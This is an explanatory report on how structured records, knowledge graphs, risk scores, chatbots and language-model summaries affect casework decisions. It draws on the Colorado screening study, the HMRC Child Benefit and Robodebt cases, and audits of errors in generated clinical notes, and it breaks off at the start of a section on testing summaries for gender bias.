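# Human judgement and algorithmic advice in casework: when structured data tools improve decisions

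## Casework decisions and the tools that inform them

Casework is the part of public and charitable service in which people decide what to do about a particular person or family. Child protection, adult social care, welfare benefits and asylum all depend on it. A caseworker is anyone who assesses, decides on or follows up such cases. The worker hears or reads an account of someone's life, considers it against the law and the help available, and acts. Much of the account is in case notes, the free-text entries that workers add to a file. A family with years of agency contact can have more notes than anyone has time to read before the next decision is due.

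Agencies use software to store the account of a case in structured fields, to predict what will happen to the person, and to answer questions or shorten files using language models (programs that generate text). A single case involves several decisions, and how much the software helps depends on which one the worker faces.

### One case, from first report to closure

Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry all week and has a bruise on one arm. The procedures described below are real, though they come from two countries.

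Child protection agencies must first decide whether to investigate a report, a step known as screening. US agencies received 4.365 million reports, or "referrals", in the federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's analysis of the federal figures. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the routine in one large Colorado county. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and in most cases a team of about five reviews it the next weekday morning. Someone reads the caller's account aloud. One member looks up the family's earlier contact with the agency, then criminal justice records, then past investigators' notes, while a colleague types the main points into a shared document. The team discusses the case until everyone agrees. It sends an investigator to about 30 percent of referrals,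 and families it screens out often never learn that anyone reported them.

About three quarters of the discussions with reliable time stamps took less than 15 minutes, but a minority ran much longer and raised the average to 20. The team does not see the boy's medical history, and probably nobody in the room has met him.

England's national guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, sets deadlines for the later stages. A qualified supervisor or manager has one working day from the referral to choose a response. The boy may need immediate protection, or he may be a "child in need", meaning that he is disabled or is unlikely to reach a reasonable level of health or development without services. If there is reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, the local authority has a legal duty to make enquiries.

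The lead practitioner then assesses what the boy needs. They normally have up to 45 working days from the referral to finish the assessment, and must record the reasons for taking longer. By now they have far more information, from home visits, a conversation with the boy (alone, where possible), his school and doctor, and earlier assessments. The assessment covers his development, his parents' capacity to look after him, and the wider family and surroundings.

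The difficulty is reading all the case information and writing it up. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers, who reported working an average of 45 hours a week. They spent an average of 11 hours in face-to-face contact with families and 29 on computer work or paperwork.

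Money may be part of the trouble at home, which raises a different kind of decision. Rules determine whether the boy's mother is eligible for help with food. In the US food-assistance programme, SNAP, eligibility depends on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) sets out. The worker has the mother's documents and the rulebook. The difficulty is the number of rulebooks, because a charity's caseworker often guides clients through a dozen or more programmes, as *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) points out.

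The worker then has to decide what to do next, and revisit that decision as the case continues. In England, the worker draws up a plan with the family and the other agencies, stating who will do what. If a formal conference finds that the boy is likely to suffer significant harm, he gets a child protection plan, which is first reviewed within three months and then at least every six months. Neglect is hard to review because parents can make small improvements that do not last. The test in the guidance is whether the change is "sufficient and sustained", and a worker can only apply it by comparing recent notes with those from months earlier.

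Closing a case is also a decision. A child protection plan ends when practitioners judge that the child is no longer likely to suffer significant harm, or for a simpler reason, such as the child moving abroad permanently. The worker must still ask whether the family needs other support before closing the case altogether.

A tool that helps at screening may be useless at review, and vice versa, because workers lack different things at each stage. The screening team has only minutes to decide and little information, most of it about the past. By the time of a review, the worker has weeks and a thick file but too little free time to read it.

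### Five kinds of tool

A structured record holds case information in fixed fields, such as dates, categories and tick boxes. The boy's might show a date of birth, an address, "neglect" picked from a list of allegation types, and the number 2 under previous referrals. Workers can search and count fields easily. But Research in Practice notes that fields don't easily capture the richness of people's experiences, and that definitions vary, so two agencies' figures may not be comparable.

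A knowledge graph is a record made of entities (people, places, events) joined by named relations. The boy and his grandmother are two entities, joined by the relation "lives with". Another relation might join the grandmother's partner to a police call-out at a different address. The worker sees a diagram or a list of these connections and can follow them, for instance to find out whether an adult in this house also appears in another family's file.

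A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from past records to predict a defined outcome. In the Colorado county, the outcome is the child's removal into foster care within two years. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the child and household and converts the total into a probability. Its developers fitted the weights to roughly 500,000 earlier records of referred children. The team sees a whole-number score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently. The chance of removal rises very unevenly with the score, from below 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20.

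That score is based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not take the teacher's call into account. It also estimates danger rather than how much a visit would help, so a child whose family already has an open case may score 20 but gain little from another investigation.

A question-answering chatbot takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer in prose. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe one that their organisation, Nava, built for workers who help people claim benefits. North Yorkshire has a chatbot for legislation and policy. It also has a tool that searches the case file, so a social worker can ask for a family's safety plan and get a summary of the relevant notes and reports.

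A generated summary is a shorter text that a language model writes from case notes, transcripts or recordings. Iriss, a Scottish social services charity, describes Magic Notes, a product for social workers that records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts the case note, including action points. Other summaries condense an existing file. *Designing LLM-Based Support for Homelessness Caseworkers*, by Nelson, Wang and colleagues, reports that participating caseworkers saw summaries of their case notes as a way to understand clients better.

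Fields, graphs and summaries all depend on encoding, the step that turns an account into data or text. Encoding can produce an assumed fact, a statement that is recorded as established although its source had not shown it to be true. Later readers can check a recorded statement if they have its provenance, the link back to who said it, when, and where in the file.

### Arranging evidence and recommending an answer

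Structured records, graphs and summaries arrange evidence, which changes what the worker sees and in what order, but they leave the conclusion open. A chatbot that replies "yes, she qualifies" recommends an answer. Iriss similarly distinguishes between using language models in social work to sort and summarise information and using them to replace the worker's own thinking.

A risk score can inform a decision or dictate it, depending on how an agency uses it. The Colorado score came with no instruction, and managers encouraged teams to look at it but left the decision entirely to them. If the county had ordered a visit to every child who scored 20, the score would have dictated the decision. A summary can also come close to a recommendation, for example if it opens with the bruise and omits the mother's explanation of it.

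The distinction matters because most of the vocabulary in this field assumes a recommendation that a worker can accept or reject. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as when a chatbot tells a caseworker that an eligible student cannot get food assistance and the caseworker sends the student away. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the chatbot tells the caseworker that the student is eligible, but the caseworker distrusts it and sends the student away.

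An override is any human decision that departs from what the tool recommends, and it may be right or wrong. Suppose an agency treats high scores as a recommendation to investigate. A family with a long history scores 19, but the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect in law, so the team screens it out. Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado teams trained on examples like this before they used the tool. They also practised the reverse, where state law requires an investigation because a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history.

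Complementarity means that a person using a tool decides better than either would alone. Suppose a worker gets 70 decisions in 100 right, the tool gets 80, and the worker using the tool gets 75. The tool has helped the worker, but by this measure the agency would do better using the tool alone. Complementarity would require more than 80. It is most plausible when each has information the other lacks, as when a score summarises ten years of family history and the worker knows what the child's teacher said yesterday.

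To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided unaided. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the usual design. Its 400 participants, recruited online, answered questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities, then answered again with a language model's help. Overreliance is changing a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, and underreliance is keeping a wrong answer despite good advice. A summary or graph may offer no answer to accept or refuse, so overreliance takes a less obvious form, in which the worker believes something false in it or doesn't notice that it left something out.

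### What counts as a better decision

The simplest measure is accuracy against an expert's answer. It works well for eligibility, where the rules usually determine a correct answer, and Gosciak and colleagues built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions for this purpose. Accuracy is a poor measure for screening, because experts can say whether they would have investigated the boy but cannot know what would have happened to him. They may also share the habits of the workers they are assessing.

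Later harm makes the child's own future the standard. The obvious outcome to count, removal into foster care, is a poor one, because the agency itself decides on removals. Grimon and Mills went to hospital records instead. They counted six kinds of visit for each child:

- high-priority admissions
- injuries
- emergency visits that proper care might have prevented
- visits linked to drugs or alcohol
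- visits that doctors coded as maltreatment
- assaults and self-harm

They put the six counts on a common scale before averaging them, so that rare events weigh as much as frequent ones. Counting starts 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The measure is still only a proxy for harm, since many neglected children never reach a hospital and many well-cared-for children are hurt in ordinary accidents.

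Consistency means that people in the same circumstances get the same decision, whoever handles the file. It does not guarantee that the decision is right. Participants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of food-assistance applications, said that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently, so applicants could not predict how an office would treat them.

Groups can differ in how often the agency intervenes and in what happens to the children afterwards, and a tool can reduce one disparity without changing the other. An example of the first is investigating Black children more often than white children with the same risk score, though that comparison is fair only if a given score indicates the same danger in both groups. An example of the second is one group continuing to be injured more often than another.

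Time, such as minutes per discussion or hours per week at the keyboard, is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. A screening team could halve its meeting time by not reading families' histories, and a worker who accepts a summary unread saves more time than one who checks it. A longer meeting can also be better if the extra ten minutes go to the one referral that needed them. Saved hours may not reach families either. Research in Practice points out that social workers already exceed their contracted hours, so the most likely effect of a faster tool is a shorter working week. That would be a real benefit to an exhausted workforce, but it wouldn't show that their decisions had improved.

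### What each kind of study can show

No single study design captures all of this. Researchers who give the same past cases to caseworkers and to a statistical formula learn which predicts better, but not what happens once caseworkers can see the formula's output.

Experiments that vary the quality of advice fill part of that gap. The researcher knows the right answer and decides when the tool will be wrong, and so can count instances of overreliance and underreliance. Experiments on records, graphs and summaries can likewise test whether readers find a fact faster or notice an error. These experiments are less realistic than actual casework, because participants are often not caseworkers and their mistakes don't harm any child. Grimon and Mills doubt that results from online experiments, or from medical trials on old case files, apply to complex social policy settings.

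Randomised trials in working agencies, including child protection agencies, assign the tool to cases at random, so a difference in later harm that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the tool. Such trials need thousands of cases because serious harm is rare, and each one tests a particular tool in a particular office. Complementarity is also hard to test this way, because it requires a comparison with the algorithm deciding alone. Legal and practical constraints ruled out such an arm in Colorado, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed.

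Natural experiments use a change or rule that the researchers did not arrange, such as the date an agency adopted a score or the cutoff above which a rule applies. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers can mistake another change in the same months for the effect of the tool. A comparison around a cutoff avoids much of that problem, but it covers only cases near the cutoff and leaves out the children at highest and lowest risk.

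Interviews and pilots come closest to daily work. They can show why a team ignores a score, or what a social worker corrects in a draft before signing it. Pilots can also measure how long the work takes. But without a comparison group and some check on the outcome, a worker's impression that the tool improved a decision isn't enough to show that it did.

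## How forms and knowledge graphs turn accounts into recorded facts

Suppose that three weeks after the teacher's call, the boy's social worker visits his home and then, on Monday 9 March, types a short note into the file:

> Neighbour heard shouting on Tuesday. Mother says her partner left a while ago. Child quiet at school.

The note is vague, but a careful reader can see where. A neighbour heard shouting, but the worker has not written down who was shouting or in which house. The mother said her partner left "a while ago", which could mean ten days or a year. Somebody, probably a teacher, described the boy as quiet, which may or may not be unusual for him. When a worker or a program encodes the note, most of this vagueness disappears, often replaced by assumptions recorded as facts.

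### The note as a form

The agency also needs the information as a structured record. The form below, like the note, is invented, but its required fields and drop-down lists are common in casework software.

| Field | What the system stores | What the note supports |
|---|---|---|
| Type of concern (required, choose one) | Domestic abuse | Shouting by someone |
| Date of incident (required) | 3 March | "Tuesday", probably last week's |
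| Source of information (required, choose one) | Neighbour | A neighbour, the mother and someone unnamed |
| Date partner left (required) | 9 March | "A while ago" |
| Child present at incident (tick for yes) | No | Nothing |

The list of concerns has no entry for shouting with an unknown cause, so the worker picks the nearest one, "Domestic abuse". This forced category is a claim about two people and their relationship, but the neighbour might have heard the mother shouting at her son, or a television.

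The default date does more damage. The worker cannot save the form without a date for the partner's departure, the calendar opens at today's date, and the worker, who has four more visits to write up, accepts it. Neither date looks odd by itself, but anyone who reads the two together will conclude nearly the opposite of what the mother said: that the partner was still living in the home on 3 March, when the neighbour heard shouting, and moved out six days later.

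The source field holds only one name, so the neighbour is recorded as the source of everything, including the partner's departure, which the neighbour never mentioned. If the partner turns out to be living there after all, a later reader will not know that it was the mother who said he had left.

The worker left the tick box empty because nobody had asked whether the boy was there. The database stores an empty box as "No", so on screen the entry looks the same as one from a worker who asked and learned that the boy was out at football.

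### The note as a graph

A knowledge graph has no drop-down list, so it avoids some of these problems. It stores relations, each written as subject, relation, object. The note might become:

- neighbour, heard, shouting
- shouting, took place at, family home
- partner, partner of, mother
- partner, left, family home
- child, is, quiet

The graph improves on the form by linking the neighbour only to the shouting. But it leaves out "Mother says". A relation has three slots and none is for the speaker, so the graph records her statement about the partner as a fact about him. There is no slot for time either, so the graph shows him both as her partner and as having left, without indicating whether the relationship is over. The second relation is a guess, because the neighbour may have heard shouting from the street.

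A graph can also merge two people into one, an error that a single form cannot introduce. The boy's grandmother has a partner too, the man with the police call-out. If an earlier note calls him only "partner", a program that merges entities with matching names will treat him and the mother's partner as the same man. The graph then links the mother's partner to a police call-out that he had nothing to do with. Every other relation attached to either man also moves to the merged entity, so the error affects anyone who follows a link from it.

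### How a language model builds the graph

Entering relations by hand is slow, and developers now use language models to extract them from text. *CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes one such system, built for US court opinions about human smuggling. In these opinions, as in case files, the same person appears under several descriptions.

The model first replaces expressions that refer to the same thing with a single name, so "the defendant" and "the driver" might both become "A.Y.". It handles one type at a time, starting with people, then places, then routes and four other types, because the developers expect it to make more mistakes when it handles them all at once. In the boy's note, "her partner" almost certainly means the mother's partner, although grammatically it could also mean the neighbour's. If a following note began "He came back on Friday", the reference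 would be harder to resolve because "he" could be the partner or the boy.

A program then cuts the rewritten text into overlapping chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). For each chunk, the model lists the entities and then the relations between them, following instructions that define each type and exclude courts and other government bodies. Finally, the program combines the results and merges entities whose names and types match exactly. This crude rule would merge two men who both appear as "partner", and it keeps "San Antonio" separate from "San Antonio, Texas" unless the first step has already given them the same name.

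Meher and colleagues ran the system on 20 opinions of about 2,000 words each and compared it with GraphRAG, a general graph-building program they had adapted only slightly. Duplicate nodes, which are extra entries for something already in the graph, made up 30.38 percent of all nodes with GraphRAG and 20.27 percent with the system. Irrelevant nodes, such as "appeal process", made up 27.41 percent with GraphRAG and 16.89 percent with the system. In a follow-up on the same cases, *Inside CORE-KG*, Meher and Domeniconi (2025) switched off one part of the system at a time. Their averages for the two original systems differ slightly from the earlier ones.

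| Version | Duplicate nodes | Irrelevant nodes | Nodes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 30.53% | 27.43% | 77 |
| CORE-KG without the reference step | 26.01% | 17.37% | 46 |
| CORE-KG without the detailed instructions | 21.15% | 28.86% | 68 |
| Full CORE-KG | 20.28% | 16.65% | 41 |

The reference step accounts for most of the reduction in duplicates, and the instructions account for nearly all of the reduction in irrelevant nodes. Without the reference step, one road had three entries ("Interstate Highway 35", "I-35" and "Interstate"), as did the main defendant. Even with the full system, about one node in five was a duplicate.

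These figures measure how tidy the graphs are. Nobody used the graphs to decide anything, and there was no correct graph to compare them with, so a subject expert reviewed the duplicates and identified the irrelevant nodes. The rates also don't count wrong merges, so a program that merged every person in a case into a single node would have no duplicate people. Meher and colleagues give an example in which their system rightly kept similar phrases apart, but they report no rate for this. Duplicates may well be the bigger nuisance for an analyst of smuggling networks, but in child protection I would worry more about wrong merges, since they can add somebody else's history to a parent's record.

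Relevance also depends on the purpose. The instructions exclude courts, but a court order could be the most important entry in the boy's file. Meher and Domeniconi noticed that the version without detailed instructions kept some useful information, such as where a passenger had been sitting in the car.

### When a missing record counts as a "no"

The extraction step can also miss a relation in the text. In one smuggling case, the version without the reference step listed a "65 mile marker" but didn't connect it to anything, although the opinion did. The harm from such a gap depends on how the software, or the person reading the screen, interprets it.

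The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the record as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption works well when the record is complete. For example, if a library's system shows no loan for a book, the book is not on loan. But a case file is never complete. The graph of the boy's note has no relation between the boy and the shouting, so a closed-world search for children who were present will leave him out, just as the empty tick box did.

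HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, acted on a similar inference about thousands of parents. It pays Child Benefit, which generally goes only to people living in the UK, and some claimants move abroad without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office matched claimants against airline data and told HMRC which ones appeared to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. It immediately suspended payments and wrote to the claimants asking for evidence that they lived in the UK.

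A missing return flight can have other explanations. People from Northern Ireland who flew out and came home through Ireland crossed a land border, so there was no return flight to record. The data also showed intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother who was recorded as taking a flight she never checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis. Sometimes the data were wrong. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who flew from Heathrow to Vienna for a five-day family holiday and flew back to Heathrow. HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

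HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked in payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, and this check removed 12 percent of matches before anyone lost a payment. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

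The flight data had some value. The National Audit Office estimates that 38 percent of the matches investigated in the rollout were confirmed as ineligible, compared with 54 percent in the pilot, though changes in the process make the two figures hard to compare. Another 59 percent of the rollout cases proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. These results justify asking claimants where they live, but not stopping their payments before they can answer. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments, and it has restored the early payroll check.

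### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme filled gaps in its data with a calculated figure. Starting in 2015, it looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Their entitlement depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office normally had only an annual total from each employer, with dates of employment.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The software spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the agency demanded repayment.

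A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this example, a simplified income test reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

Her annual earnings are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year, so the software divides her earnings by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, although she actually owes nothing. In the scheme's early version, a ten percent recovery fee could raise the supposed debt to A$6,435.

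This debt results from assuming that she worked all year and earned the same amount every fortnight. If the employer had given the right dates, the average would have been A$2,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked, and no debt would have appeared. However, correct dates do not help people with irregular shifts. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are also unlikely to have steady earnings over a tax year.

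The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) describes a real case much like the invented one. Ms H left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She did not respond to the first letter, and the system raised a debt of A$5,874.53, which the agency eventually cut to zero. Mr S, a casual security guard, responded and confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, without realising that the software would then average it. His debt of A$3,777.43 also fell to zero. Other debts were reduced but not cancelled, including one that fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21, so the discrepancies sometimes reflected a real overpayment.

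Duplicate entities caused errors here too. Some people had declared their earnings correctly but under a different name for the employer, such as "Maccas" for "MacDonalds". The software could fail to match the two names and treat the income as undeclared. A compliance officer could have resolved this with a business-register search or a conversation.

The agency's officers used to ask people for payslips and, if necessary, use legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Internal guidelines allowed averaging only after officers had tried every other way to find the person's actual income. But they could investigate only about 20,000 cases a year this way, and the agency planned about 783,000 automated interventions for 2016–17. It achieved this partly by no longer asking employers for records, which left individuals to find payslips from as far back as 2010.

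The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information that the agency had at the time. But correct arithmetic on an assumed income still gives a wrong debt. Later findings have also overtaken the Ombudsman's conclusion, including the National Anti-Corruption Commission's finding that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging did not comply with the income calculation required by social security law and often gave inaccurate results. It also found that the demands had caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Mortgage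 Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay the money it had collected.

### Storing statements as claims

A record can avoid many of these errors if it stores what people said, with the provenance attached, and leaves open whether they were right. Each statement becomes a claim with a speaker, a date, a status and the passage it came from. The boy's note would look like this:

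| Claim | Speaker | Date of event | Status | Source passage, note of 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was shouting | Neighbour | Probably 3 March | Reported, unconfirmed | "Neighbour heard shouting on Tuesday" |
| Partner has left | Mother | Unknown, before 9 March | Reported, unconfirmed | "Mother says her partner left a while ago" |
| Child is quiet at school | Unknown | Unknown | Speaker to be identified | "Child quiet at school" |

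A graph can hold the same information if each claim is a separate entity. Several relations then replace the single relation "partner, left, family home". They record that the claim concerns the partner's departure, that the mother made it, that it is unconfirmed, and that it comes from the note of 9 March. A search for the partner's whereabouts would return the mother's statement and its date. If the software has treated two men as one, a worker can use the source passages to separate their records.

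*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a working system with similar rules. It turns professionals' records, including those of a mediator in workplace injury disputes, into material for AI agents. The system separates direct observations from reported and inferred ones, marks missing fields, and keeps conflicting accounts side by side with their sources. The report is useful here as an example of design, but its evaluation scored the agents' answers to professional questions, which doesn't show that caseworkers would decide better.

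When Ms H first claimed benefit, she told the agency that she had left her job. A record that kept both accounts would have shown her statement beside the employer's dates, making the conflict visible before anyone calculated a debt. The Ombudsman similarly recommended that when people said they had stopped working for an employer, the agency should check whether its own files already showed this.

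The claims table requires more data entry than the form. The form had four required entries and a tick box, while the table has three rows of five cells each, and the worker has to decide what counts as a separate claim. Software can fill in the source passage, the author and the date of the note. A language model could suggest the speaker, although it may suggest the wrong one. A person has to set the status and update it whenever someone confirms or disputes the claim. We can still only guess how many minutes this would add to a case, but social workers who already spend most of their week on computer work have little time to spare. HMRC and the Australian agency both gave up checks that took skilled staff time, and a provenance field that workers fill in carelessly would be little better than the default date.

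An agency could limit the extra work by requiring full provenance only for statements that a decision depends on, such as whether the partner still lives in the home. For everything else, a "not known" option in each required field takes one click and would have kept 9 March out of the boy's record.

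## How generated summaries add, drop and reword facts

A generated summary has no required fields or three-slot relations, so it could keep every qualification in the social worker's note, including "Mother says" and "a while ago", but language models often drop or change such details. When a summary starts from a recorded visit, the account also goes through several steps before anyone reads it, and each step can introduce errors.

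### From recording to template

If a mother nods when a worker asks whether her partner has moved out, an audio recording captures the question but not the answer. Some speech is also inaudible. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 simulated medical consultations through three commercial products that draft clinical notes. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might wrongly withhold the drug.

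Software then turns the sound into a transcript, which requires identifying both the words and the speaker. Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked physicians at a Californian health system to check drafts of their own visit notes (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another attributed a clinician's remark about side effects to the patient. The physicians saw only the finished drafts, so these mistakes may have entered after transcription. On a home visit, the same kind of mistake could attribute the grandmother's opinion of the partner to the mother.

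Next, a language model selects from the transcript and rewrites it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to the speech, while writing a record requires judgement about what to keep. People also change their minds as they talk. In an example from Fox and colleagues' collection, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but a draft recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

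Finally, the software fits the text under the headings of a template. A heading can act like a required field on a form, because the model may fill it even if the conversation didn't cover it. For ten consultations without an examination, such as telephone calls, Fox and colleagues found drafts that presented the patient's own account as physical examination findings. A social work template with the heading "Child's wishes and feelings" would carry a similar risk if nobody had spoken to the boy alone.

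Summarising an existing file requires no recording or transcript, but a person or a program still has to choose which notes the model reads. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own answer. One physician complained that it had summarised just two notes. Newer models accept far more text but don't necessarily use all of it well.

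### Four kinds of error

Suppose the agency's software produces this summary of the note of 9 March. Like the note, it is invented.

> A neighbour heard the mother and her partner arguing on Tuesday. The partner has now left the home. The home was clean and tidy.

The final sentence is an *invention*, a statement with no basis in the source. The worker wrote nothing about the state of the home. Because the case began with a hungry child, this false reassurance could do more harm than anything else in the summary. Hospital staff who tried a note-drafting product reported similar inventions about patients' living arrangements and smoking, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*.

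The argument between the mother and her partner is an *unsupported inference*, a conclusion that goes further than the source. The note mentions shouting and a partner but does not connect them. Such inferences are plausible, but while some are right, others are wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a generated summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication. The reason in the full record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

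The boy's quietness at school has disappeared. This is an *omission*, the absence of something in the source that the reader needs.

The summary's account of the partner's departure shows a *change of tone or certainty*. It presents what the mother said about him as fact and replaces "a while ago" with "now". A summary that kept the last sentence of the note but changed "quiet" to "withdrawn" would alter the tone, since "withdrawn" sounds like a symptom. Medical summaries contain similar changes. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports several cases in which a physician said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given.

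A generated summary creates assumed facts when it adds invented details, includes unsupported inferences, or makes a claim sound more certain than it was in the source. Omitting facts doesn't create assumed facts, but a reader can still draw a false conclusion from what remains.

Researchers usually call unsupported content "hallucination", but they differ on whether to include reasonable inferences, and this has a large effect on error counts. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, ran an automated checker on notes from 100 medical conversations. It flagged an average of 35.2 percent of the content when it required literal support and 9.1 percent when it accepted reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators flagged 10.4 percent. The team works for a company that sells such a product, so it has an interest in the lower figure, but the human annotators' result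 was close to that figure. The stricter standard may suit child protection better. A summary might reasonably infer that the mother and her partner were arguing, but the social worker is supposed to find out whether they were.

### How often reviewers find errors

Most published counts come from medicine. Reported hallucination rates there run from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. Several audits also counted omissions. Williams and colleagues (2025) examined summaries by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Doctors marked individual sentences for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025).

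| Audit | What reviewers examined | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft visit notes from 2024 | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency department summaries | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians' comments on 147 chart summaries from 2024 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences from 450 notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
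| Fox and colleagues | 565 draft notes from 2026 | 143 of 618 errors | 181 of 618 errors |

These rates have different denominators, so Asgari and colleagues' 1.47 percent can't be compared directly with Williams and colleagues' 42 percent. The 1.47 percent is a share of sentences and amounts to about 190 of them, or two for every five notes. Kahl and colleagues counted only what ten physicians chose to mention. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study judged most errors mild or moderate, but 19 of the 356 notes had one that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

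Fox and colleagues' audit covers the most recent products and shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. A language model searched the 565 drafts twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The remaining 618 errors were in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. The products had no patient records to draw on. Excluding invented names and dates that a record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8 percent.

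The team then repeated the review on 115 of the notes. One model found errors in 27.8 percent of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and in 96.5 percent when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. When a supplier quotes an error rate, an agency therefore needs to know what the reviewers counted as errors.

The audits also differ on which error is more common. Omissions outnumber inventions in most of them, but not in Fox and colleagues' audit, perhaps because a strict reviewer can nearly always defend leaving something out. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* is another exception. It compared 2,160 items in simulated medication histories with a human record and found 36 wrong entries and 10 missing ones.

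Human reviewers also disagree about omissions and errors. In Bedi and colleagues' *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked important sentences from doctor–patient conversations that a summary had left out. One marked 27 of 826 sentences and the other 31, and their agreement score implies that both marked only about 21 of the same sentences. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

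People's own notes contain errors too. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox's team used language models to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the conversations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A fair test of a drafting tool would compare its errors with those of a worker typing up the visit at the end of the day.

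Error rates for medical summaries may not carry over to casework, because case notes are mostly about relationships and daily life, while medical notes are full of doses and test results. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that models were poor at capturing the personal and emotional side of medical conversations, so casework summaries could well be worse.

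### Rickman's test: the same person as a man and as a woman

Checking summaries one at a time can miss a pattern that appears only when many are compared. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians reported bias in 4 of 356 notes, but a physician reading Mrs Smith's summary cannot see how the model would have described Mr Smith.

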